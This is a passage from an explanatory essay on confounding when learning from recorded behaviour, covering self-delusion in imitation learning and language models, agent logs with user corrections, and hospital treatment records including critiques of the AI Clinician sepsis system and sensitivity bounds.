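P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ over θ′ of P(θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), which is the evidence from the choice, and keeps the evidence from the result. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first gives 0/0, because the expert never finds a frog.

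The right formula depends on the causal order, which can't be inferred from the log. If a host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the log would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified.

Ortega and colleagues also describe when the problem disappears. Conditioning on the model's own actions does no harm if no hidden variable affects both the actions and the observations. The two formulas also give the same result if the model learns θ before it chooses. They give nearly the same result if the observations soon reveal the task, because the choice then adds little evidence. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem by treating the action as an outside input with no probability of its own.

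### When a losing choice looks better

The error can reinforce itself over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows all these probabilities but not which arm is best.

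Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That should count against arm 3, because a loss is only a third as likely from the best arm as from any other. But the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. If the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the odds on arm 3 against each other arm are multiplied by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so arm 3 looks better after the loss than it did before the pull. The table shows the imitator's probability that arm 3 is the best, starting from 20%.

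| Pulls of arm 3 | Own pulls treated as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| One loss | 33% | 8% |
| Three losses and one win | 97% | 3% |

Three losses and one win is an average result for a bad arm. An imitator that starts on a bad arm can therefore become almost certain that this arm is the best one.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its pulls as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs. Six runs is a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

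The imitator can act correctly by sampling a value of θ from the second posterior and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, which balances trying new options against using the best one found so far. Here it follows from imitating an expert while treating past actions as interventions, though people often use it as a rule of thumb. Under broad conditions, the imitator's behaviour converges to the expert's.

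### Factual and counterfactual training signals

The second posterior requires a causal model, whereas a neural network trained on logs provides only predictions. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a different way to train the network, with an expert present who knows θ. Each round has three steps:

1. The network predicts the expert's action. A program draws an action from this prediction and executes it.
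2. The expert says what she would have done. The network's loss is −log of the probability it gave to her action. Her action is then discarded, and the record keeps the one the program executed.
3. The environment responds, and the loss is −log of the probability the network gave to that response.

Ortega and colleagues call the signal in step 2 counterfactual, because it concerns an action that may not have been taken, and the signal in step 3 factual. The actions in the record now come from a network that had no access to θ, so they provide no evidence about θ beyond their results. In the game with the boxes, picking box 1 now leads to a frog half the time, and the network learns to predict the prize with probability ½. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network learns to treat all its past actions as interventions.

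The procedure resembles DAgger, in which the expert also labels situations the learner has reached. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone predicts the expert better. But when the expert knows something hidden from the learner, her answers remain necessary no matter how well the clone predicts her or how long the log is.

A fixed log can't supply the counterfactual signal. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 but the network picks box 2. The program can't continue with another recorded game in which the expert opened box 2, because in that game the prize was in box 2. Even a log with every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from such a log an open problem and said that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable. The instruments and proxies used to deal with gusts and icy roads rely on such assumptions.

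### Learning from its own results

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) retrain the model on its own actions instead of relying on the expert. In one of their examples, an expert trader knows whether a stock will rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. A model that lacks this knowledge predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. After it trades for a while and trains on the results, half of which are losses, it stops predicting a guaranteed profit. It still trades no better than chance, because retraining corrects its predictions of profit but doesn't reveal whether the stock will rise or fall.

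They also describe a second error, which arises when a log contains players of different skill. An action is then evidence of who is playing, and so of how well the rest of the game will go. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the log comes from people who choose at random. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most people who started with a diamond later made a losing choice. A model instructed to play like a winner therefore also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would always choose two more diamonds and win. Its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued, even though it would continue differently. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy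 incoherence.

Retraining the model on its own games fixes this too. The share of games that the model starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in their setting. They also found that retraining reduced both errors in small sequence models trained on simple games.

### One model for two kinds of log

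After retraining, a team has logs of both the expert's runs and the model's own. Pooling them without labels would give misleading averages, as it did for the door with two buttons. Gasse and colleagues keep both and add a regime label, i, which is 0 for the expert's runs (observational) and 1 for the model's (interventional).

The learner first fits a single model to all the runs, with a latent variable z for the unrecorded state of the world. In both regimes, the same rules determine how z starts, how it changes after each action and what observations it produces. The regimes differ only in how actions are chosen, which may depend on z when i is 0 but not when i is 1.

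In the game with the boxes, the expert always finds the prize and the learner finds it half the time. The model can fit both facts if z is the location of the prize and only the expert's choice depends on it.

The learner then predicts the effect of its next action by averaging over z:

P(next observation | history, do(action)) = Σ over z of P(z | history, i = 1) × P(next observation | z, action)

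When i is set to 1, past actions count as the learner's own. Their probabilities don't depend on z, so they cancel out of the estimate of z, just as P(a | θ) drops out of the second posterior.

Gasse and colleagues prove that the model can represent the true process if z can take at least as many values as the real hidden state. They conclude that the estimate is unbiased, but their argument only supports the estimate being right given enough data, including enough of the learner's own runs. It doesn't rule out errors in small samples.

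A learner with few runs of its own can still benefit from the expert's log. Suppose a colour-blind person presses each of the door's buttons ten times, and each button works five times. The sighted person's log implies that button A works at least 54% of the time, so the method raises its estimate for A from 50% to 54%. It leaves B at 50% and correctly ranks A above B.

This guarantee weakens quickly in longer tasks. For a given series of actions, the expert's log limits the probability of a particular series of observations to a range whose width is

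1 − (the product of the probabilities that the expert would take each action)

If the expert would take each action with probability 0.9, the range is 0.1 wide after one step and 0.65 after ten. If the probability is 0.5, the range is 0.999 wide after ten steps, so it rules out almost no values.

Gasse and colleagues tested the method on the door and on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. They combined 512 runs by a good but imperfect expert with varying numbers of the learner's own. On both problems, their method needed fewer of the learner's runs to predict accurately than methods that ignored the expert's log or pooled the data without labels. It did at least as well as those alternatives when the observed agent was perfect, always wrong, random or strongly biased. Both are toy problems, however, and Gasse and colleagues acknowledge that learning a model with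 latent variables is itself difficult.

Labels can also help a learner that has to discover the causal structure. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, trained a network to decide which of two causal structures linked three flashing pixels in blurred images. Without perturbations, the two structures produced indistinguishable data, and the network couldn't learn the task. The network needed nearly 50,000 trials to learn it when a program sometimes switched pixels on at random, but only a few thousand when a red mark flagged each of these perturbations.

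### Asking the expert to act at random

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) changes the demonstrations instead. Several simulated agents work together, guided by intentions that the log doesn't record. With probability σ, a program replaces an agent's action with a random one. The learner uses the log to build a world model, which predicts how the surroundings respond to actions.

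Random actions remove confounding completely only if every action is random (σ = 1). In the box game, an expert who picks at random with probability σ finds the prize with probability 1 − σ/2. At σ = 0.5, a model trained on her log would predict a 75% chance of finding the prize after its own random pick, although the correct probability is 50%.

Ghosh acknowledges that mixing in some random actions doesn't fully cut the link between intention and action. The proof instead assumes that intentions affect what happens next only through logged actions. The learner can then adjust for the state and everyone's actions, and the random actions provide positivity. The prize's location violates this assumption because it directly determines what is in the box. However, if the log flagged the random picks, a learner could get the right answer from those alone.

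In three simulated tasks, the world models became more accurate as σ rose, and their errors when the agents acted adversarially fell by up to a factor of 100. Models given more accurate causal graphs also predicted better, but this relationship disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained with the same σ. Greater randomness in the actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions, so σ confounded the study's own results. The graphs still helped in some cases when the models had incomplete observations.

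Random actions did not prepare the models for new layouts. The typical error there was 1.9 times the error in the training layout when σ was 0.01, and 5.3 times when σ was 0.99. A model that was very accurate in the training layout could have a high ratio without making large errors. In a narrow corridor where two agents had to let each other pass, random moves could also disrupt the cooperation that the log was meant to record. Ghosh advises against uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

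### Language models reading their own words

In a conversation, a language model's earlier words are its actions and the user's words are observations. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. In its training data, people who named an author often knew who it was, so the model may go on as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

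To avoid this, the model would need to treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues point out that this greatly increases what the model has to learn. Three words with two possible values each can form 8 histories, or 64 if each word can also come from either party.

A direct test would need a fact that the model can't infer. The experimenter would compare the model's confidence in an answer after guessing it with its confidence after an informed person states the same answer. Its confidence should rise after the person's statement but not after its own guess. Several recent experiments examine related behaviour but don't make this comparison.

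Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, come closest. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. They edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and scored each new answer on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. More errors in the history led to more new errors at turn 100, including in larger models. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected.

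The editing shows that the errors in the history caused the later ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors. This could be a form of self-delusion, in which the model treats its mistakes as evidence of a careless author, or simple imitation of a pattern. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Also, every number in the task is in the list, so a model can use reasoning to work out the sum afresh. Reasoning can't reveal a fact that is missing from the conversation, so the good result for reasoning models may not carry over to guesses like "Maxwell".

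The other evidence is less direct:

- *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that language models don't recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. Self-delusion would produce this result, but so could other weaknesses in handling long conversations.
- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing an agent's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred in a grid world. An agent is supposed to use its reasoning, so this influence isn't an error in itself.
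- *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that certain coding errors were 7 to 200 times as common in a model's output when the code it was given contained the same type of error. This is a correlation, and features of the project could have made the error likely in both places.

### Conversations with corrections

Logs of software agents often mix the agent's choices with a user's. Suppose an agent has to fix faults that could be in either of two files. The agent can't tell which file has the fault, but the user can see it on her screen. In 100 tasks, the agent chooses the right file 50 times. The other 50 times, the user interrupts before the edit runs and edits the right file herself.

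Every edit that ran succeeded, so a model trained on these edits will predict success whichever file it chooses, but half of its edits will fail when it works alone. Labelling the author of each edit doesn't solve this, because the agent's own edits also succeeded whenever the user let them run. The log also needs to include the blocked proposals, so that a model can learn that the agent's first choice was wrong half the time.

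The user's silence is also informative in this log, because she stayed silent only when the edit was right. A model trained on the log may still treat silence as approval when nobody is watching, even though silence is then no longer evidence that the edit was right.

Developers often leave the user's messages out of the training loss so that the model learns to write only its own side of the conversation. This doesn't by itself prevent self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues note that a loss on actions alone may be enough to learn a policy, but their method also requires the learner to have chosen the earlier actions without the hidden information. In the bandit, a model trained only to predict the expert's pulls would still learn the policy that got stuck on bad arms.

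Speaker labels can mislead as well. If people write the model's answers for training, the log records those answers as the model's, even though they drew on what the people knew. Training on answers the model wrote itself should help, and Douglas and colleagues suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning from human feedback improves language models. Their experiments used only simple games, so they don't show how large the benefit is for language models.

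The experiments on running totals and edited reasoning change a trained model's input, not its training. They therefore also don't show whether training with user corrections or interruptions causes self-delusion, or whether leaving some messages out of the loss reduces or increases it. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same corrected conversations, varying the loss and the author labels, and then give each copy the test with an unknowable fact.

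## Treatment records from hospitals

Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so hospital records mix the effect of a treatment with the reason for giving it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Treatment goes mostly to patients who were already likely to do badly, just as supervisors take over when a robot is in danger.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to some patients with an infection, and 80% of the treated patients survive, compared with 90% of the untreated. The drug may be harmful, or the doctors may have given it to the sicker patients. Whether the hospital's records can help decide between these explanations depends on how much of the doctors' knowledge they include.

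### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's methods, which produced readable rules, learned from the records that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

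Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care worked so well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The rule was right about P(death | asthma) under the care hospitals were giving. An admission decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatics home, removing the intensive care that had made the rule true, though any advantage from seeking care early might remain. Caruana (2022) considers such a model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care, but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

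Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them also received intensive care. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although they knew ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

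Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the project's records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and doctors can inspect each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. This model also learned the asthma pattern, and it gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care.

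A missing test result can also reflect a doctor's judgement. The model gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model could no longer use missing results to identify lower-risk patients.

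An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma score or by making it positive. Deleting it treats asthmatics as average, which still understates their risk. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. The expert can't estimate the correct score from the records, since they contain few asthmatics who went home with pneumonia.

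### When one dose affects the next

Hospital admission is a single decision, but doctors in intensive care change doses every few hours, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Low blood pressure is dangerous and prompts another dose, so it confounds the effect of that dose. Blood pressure also depends on the previous dose. This is called time-varying confounding, and the usual statistical adjustment for blood pressure doesn't remove it.

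In a hypothetical example, doctors give a first dose to a random half of 2,000 patients. Four hours later, pressure is low in 40% of the patients who received the dose and 80% of those who didn't. The doctors then give a second dose to 90% of patients with low pressure and 10% of those with normal pressure. Patients with normal pressure survive 90% of the time with or without the second dose. Those with low pressure survive 70% of the time with it and 50% without it.

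| Estimated survival | Two doses | No doses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received those doses | 73% | 78% |
| Usual adjustment for blood pressure | 78% | 66% |
| Correct answer | 82% | 58% |

In the first row, the drug looks harmful because most patients who received a second dose had low pressure. The second row compares patients with the same pressure, then averages over the mix of pressures in the whole log, where 60% are low. This adjustment formula worked for the door with two buttons. Here it gives only half of the drug's benefit, because it uses the same mix of pressures for both policies even though the first dose changes the mix.

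The usual adjustment, comparing patients with equal blood pressure, can make the estimate worse if the patients also differ in frailty, which the log omits. Suppose frailty lowers both blood pressure and the chance of survival. Patients whose pressure stays low despite a first dose will then tend to be frailer than patients with equally low pressure who haven't had a dose, so the comparison could make the first dose look harmful.

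The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. For two doses, it is

P(survive | do(dose 1, dose 2)) = Σ over pressure of P(pressure | dose 1) × P(survive | dose 1, pressure, dose 2)

With both doses, this gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82. With neither, it gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The g-formula is truncated factorisation applied to a series of actions. It drops the two factors that describe the doctors' habits and keeps the factor for blood pressure, so blood pressure can still respond to the first dose. It also works for policies that depend on the patient's condition. Giving everyone the first dose, and the second only to those with low pressure, would save the same 82% with fewer doses.

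Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each patient by one over the probability of receiving all the doses they did, given the record at each step. In the illustration, 360 patients with low pressure received both doses. Each has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.9), so together they count as 800. Another 60 patients received both doses despite normal pressure. Each has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.1), or 20, so together they count as 1,200. In the weighted group, 40% have low pressure, the same share as if everyone had received a first dose, and 82% survive.

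Both methods assume sequential ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's next choice is unrelated to how each patient would fare under any course of treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) say in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that observational data almost always violate this condition when nobody knows the rule behind the decisions. When clinicians look at patients and talk to them, they learn things that seldom get into the record.

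### Learning doses from intensive-care records

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors to support blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied reinforcement learning to this choice. They built their system, the AI Clinician, in four steps:

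1. They divided 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital into four-hour periods and grouped the periods into 750 patient states, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. They defined 25 actions by combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out rare transitions.
4. They assigned a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, then calculated the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

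The researchers repeated this 500 times with different groupings of the data and chose the model with the highest cautious lower estimate of performance on held-out Boston patients. They then tested it on records of 79,073 stays in other American intensive-care units, where the reward depended on whether the patient survived to hospital discharge.

Nobody had treated these patients according to the AI Clinician's policy, so the test relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another produced. The method was importance sampling, a form of inverse-probability weighting that multiplies each patient's outcome by

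Π over steps of P(action | state, new policy) / P(action | state, doctors)

The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. It also recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

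The size of the estimated gain is a reason to doubt it. In the test records, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to that rate, 84.5 corresponds to almost no deaths. This conversion is rough because the calculation discounts later outcomes, but even without discounting, 84.5 would mean that only 8% of patients died. Changing two treatments is unlikely to reduce deaths that much.

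### Criticism of the states

Doctors' choices within each of the 750 states must be unrelated to the patients' prospects, or the estimated effects of treatment will be wrong. If a state contains both moderately and severely ill patients, and doctors give more drugs to the severely ill ones, confounding by indication remains within that state.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, object to averaging the record over four-hour periods. Vasopressors act almost at once. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure could collapse, a doctor could give the drug, and the pressure could recover. The summary might then show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a learner could conclude that patients with normal pressure should receive the drug. The original record contains the dose and the low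 pressure that prompted it, but averaging removes their order.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that four-hour intervals are coarse but were an initial compromise between following rapid changes and having enough data.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had earlier tested a similar system on sepsis records from the same Boston database. Their team included three of the AI Clinician's designers. They grouped the data into 100 states and repeated the process from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so it is hard to regard any one policy as the best treatment in the data.

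### Criticism of the evaluation

Importance sampling uses few of the patient records if the new policy often differs from the doctors' decisions. If the policy recommends only one action in each state, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for 13 steps.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, whose stays averaged 13 four-hour steps. On average, only 25 patients had nonzero weight under the learned policy, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by assuming that doctors would follow its recommendation 99% of the time and take other actions 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but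 gives very small weights to those who received other treatments.

A policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models, and Gottesman and colleagues found a similar result with one of their estimators. Few people would expect such a policy to save lives. The estimate comes almost entirely from patients who received neither drug, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

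In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-drug policy but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician, which gives more vasopressors than the doctors do. They argue that if the evaluation favoured healthy patients, the AI Clinician would have recommended no treatment. This is a fair point about that bias, but the weights are supposed to correct for the better health of untreated patients. If they failed, either the states left out part of how ill patients were, or too few severely ill patients went untreated. Either problem could also distort the AI Clinician's score.

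The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All three plots were U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero, and the three plots for vasopressors were indistinguishable. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, which are far from most recommendations, so even a useless policy appears to do well.

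Some of Gottesman and colleagues' learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die, so a learning algorithm can rate minimal treatment higher even though the data contain few examples of it. The AI Clinician's designers tried to prevent this by excluding rare actions. They report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of its 750 states, so there is less evidence for the recommendations in the other 237.

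Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system. In one patient's record, their version recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. This is weak evidence about the original system, because Jeter and colleagues used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues also point out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons missing from the data.

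The two teams also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues want the learner to earn some reward for restoring blood pressure, which would make learning easier by teaching it what the drugs do within hours. Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that improving such short-term measures can worsen long-term survival, so a learner rewarded for them could favour harmful treatments.

### From old records to new patients

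In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues said the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly recommends drug doses to patients. They intended it to lead to a tool that supports clinicians' decisions. They had tested it only on past records and said it had to be tested prospectively, on new patients, before clinical use.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies how clinicians respond to such advice. As an initial step towards clinical practice, it presents the AI Clinician's recommendations in an interface where users can also explore past patients' records. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) later studied the choice of time period that Jeter and colleagues had criticised.

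A trial could avoid confounding by randomly choosing the patients whose doctors receive the recommendations. This would measure the effect of giving doctors the recommendations, which can differ from the effect of following them, just as prescribing a drug can have a different effect from taking it.

### Bounds when the log omits a cause

If the log lacks something that affected both treatment and survival, neither the g-formula nor weighting gives the right answer in general. An analyst can still calculate bounds, as for the door with two buttons. In the hospital that treats 70% of its patients, the treated survivors make up 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of all patients. If the untreated 30% had received the drug, they might all have died or all have survived. If the hospital treated everyone, survival would therefore be between 0.56 and 0.86.

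If the hospital treated no one, the 27% of patients who survived untreated (0.30 × 0.90) would still survive. The 70% who were treated might all die or all live without treatment, so overall survival would be between 27% and 97%. The ranges for the two policies overlap, so we can't tell from the log which policy is better.

Namkoong and colleagues credit bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski and note that these bounds are too wide to show whether one action is better than another. For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the ranges always overlap. The analyst has to add an assumption to rank the policies.

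One option, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause can affect treatment. Among patients with the same record, the hidden cause can change the odds of receiving the drug by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, the hidden cause does not affect treatment.

In the example, the treated patients' odds of survival are 4 to 1. If Γ is 2, the untreated patients' odds of survival with the drug must lie between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, so between 67% and 89% of them would survive. If everyone were treated, the survival rate would then be between 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.76 and 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.89 = 0.83. The same calculation gives bounds on the survival rate if no one were treated.

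| Limit on hidden confounding | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Γ = 4 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.75–0.95 |
| No limit | 0.56–0.86 | 0.27–0.97 |

When Γ is 2, the ranges do not overlap, and treating no one looks better. They meet at 2.25, which is the ratio of the two groups' odds of survival (9 to 1 and 4 to 1). Hidden confounding of that strength could explain the whole difference between the groups even if the drug did nothing, and stronger confounding could hide a benefit. The conclusion now depends on whether the doctors' unrecorded impressions could have changed the odds of treatment that much, which they easily could for a severe illness.

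### Limits over a series of decisions

Limiting how much a hidden cause can affect each decision becomes less useful as decisions accumulate. If a hidden cause can change each treatment probability by a factor of up to 1.2, the product of these probabilities over 18 four-hour steps can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden causes can affect every decision, one can almost always question the result of an off-policy evaluation.

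Namkoong and colleagues study cases in which a hidden cause affects only one decision. Their sepsis example compares two automated policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and so the antibiotics, and can also make death more likely. They assume that after this first decision, the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

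In a simulation where the true strength of the confounding was 5, the paper's bounds could identify the better policy with Γ as high as 5.6, so they gave a useful answer even when they allowed for all of the confounding present. A simpler bound could do so only up to Γ = 1.75.

In a real hospital, nobody knows the true strength of the confounding. Doctors would have to judge whether a limit of 5.6 is high enough, perhaps by comparing it with how much a recorded sign of severity changes the odds of treatment. They would also have to defend the assumption about later decisions. That assumption seems reasonable for a protocol that nurses follow closely, but less so for vasopressor doses that a doctor adjusts at the bedside.

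Simulations also show that hidden causes can make the ordinary methods give wrong results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes from a learner in a sepsis simulator. Off-policy evaluation overestimated how well the learned policy would perform. The researchers could check the estimates by running the policy in the simulator.

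Instruments or proxies may give more precise answers than bounds if the log contains suitable extra measurements. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a method of this kind on Oberst and Sontag's simulator, hiding the diabetes status of a random quarter of patients.

Real records are rarely missing information at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (2023) that an instrument can stop working if the analyst keeps only complete records. For example, if the doctor on duty influences treatment but is unrelated to how ill the patients are, the doctor could serve as an instrument. But if some doctors order a blood test for everyone and others only for patients who look very ill, keeping only patients with a test result leaves the second group of doctors with sicker patients. Chen and colleagues'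 method models how the data came to be missing, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the estimates that remain plausible.
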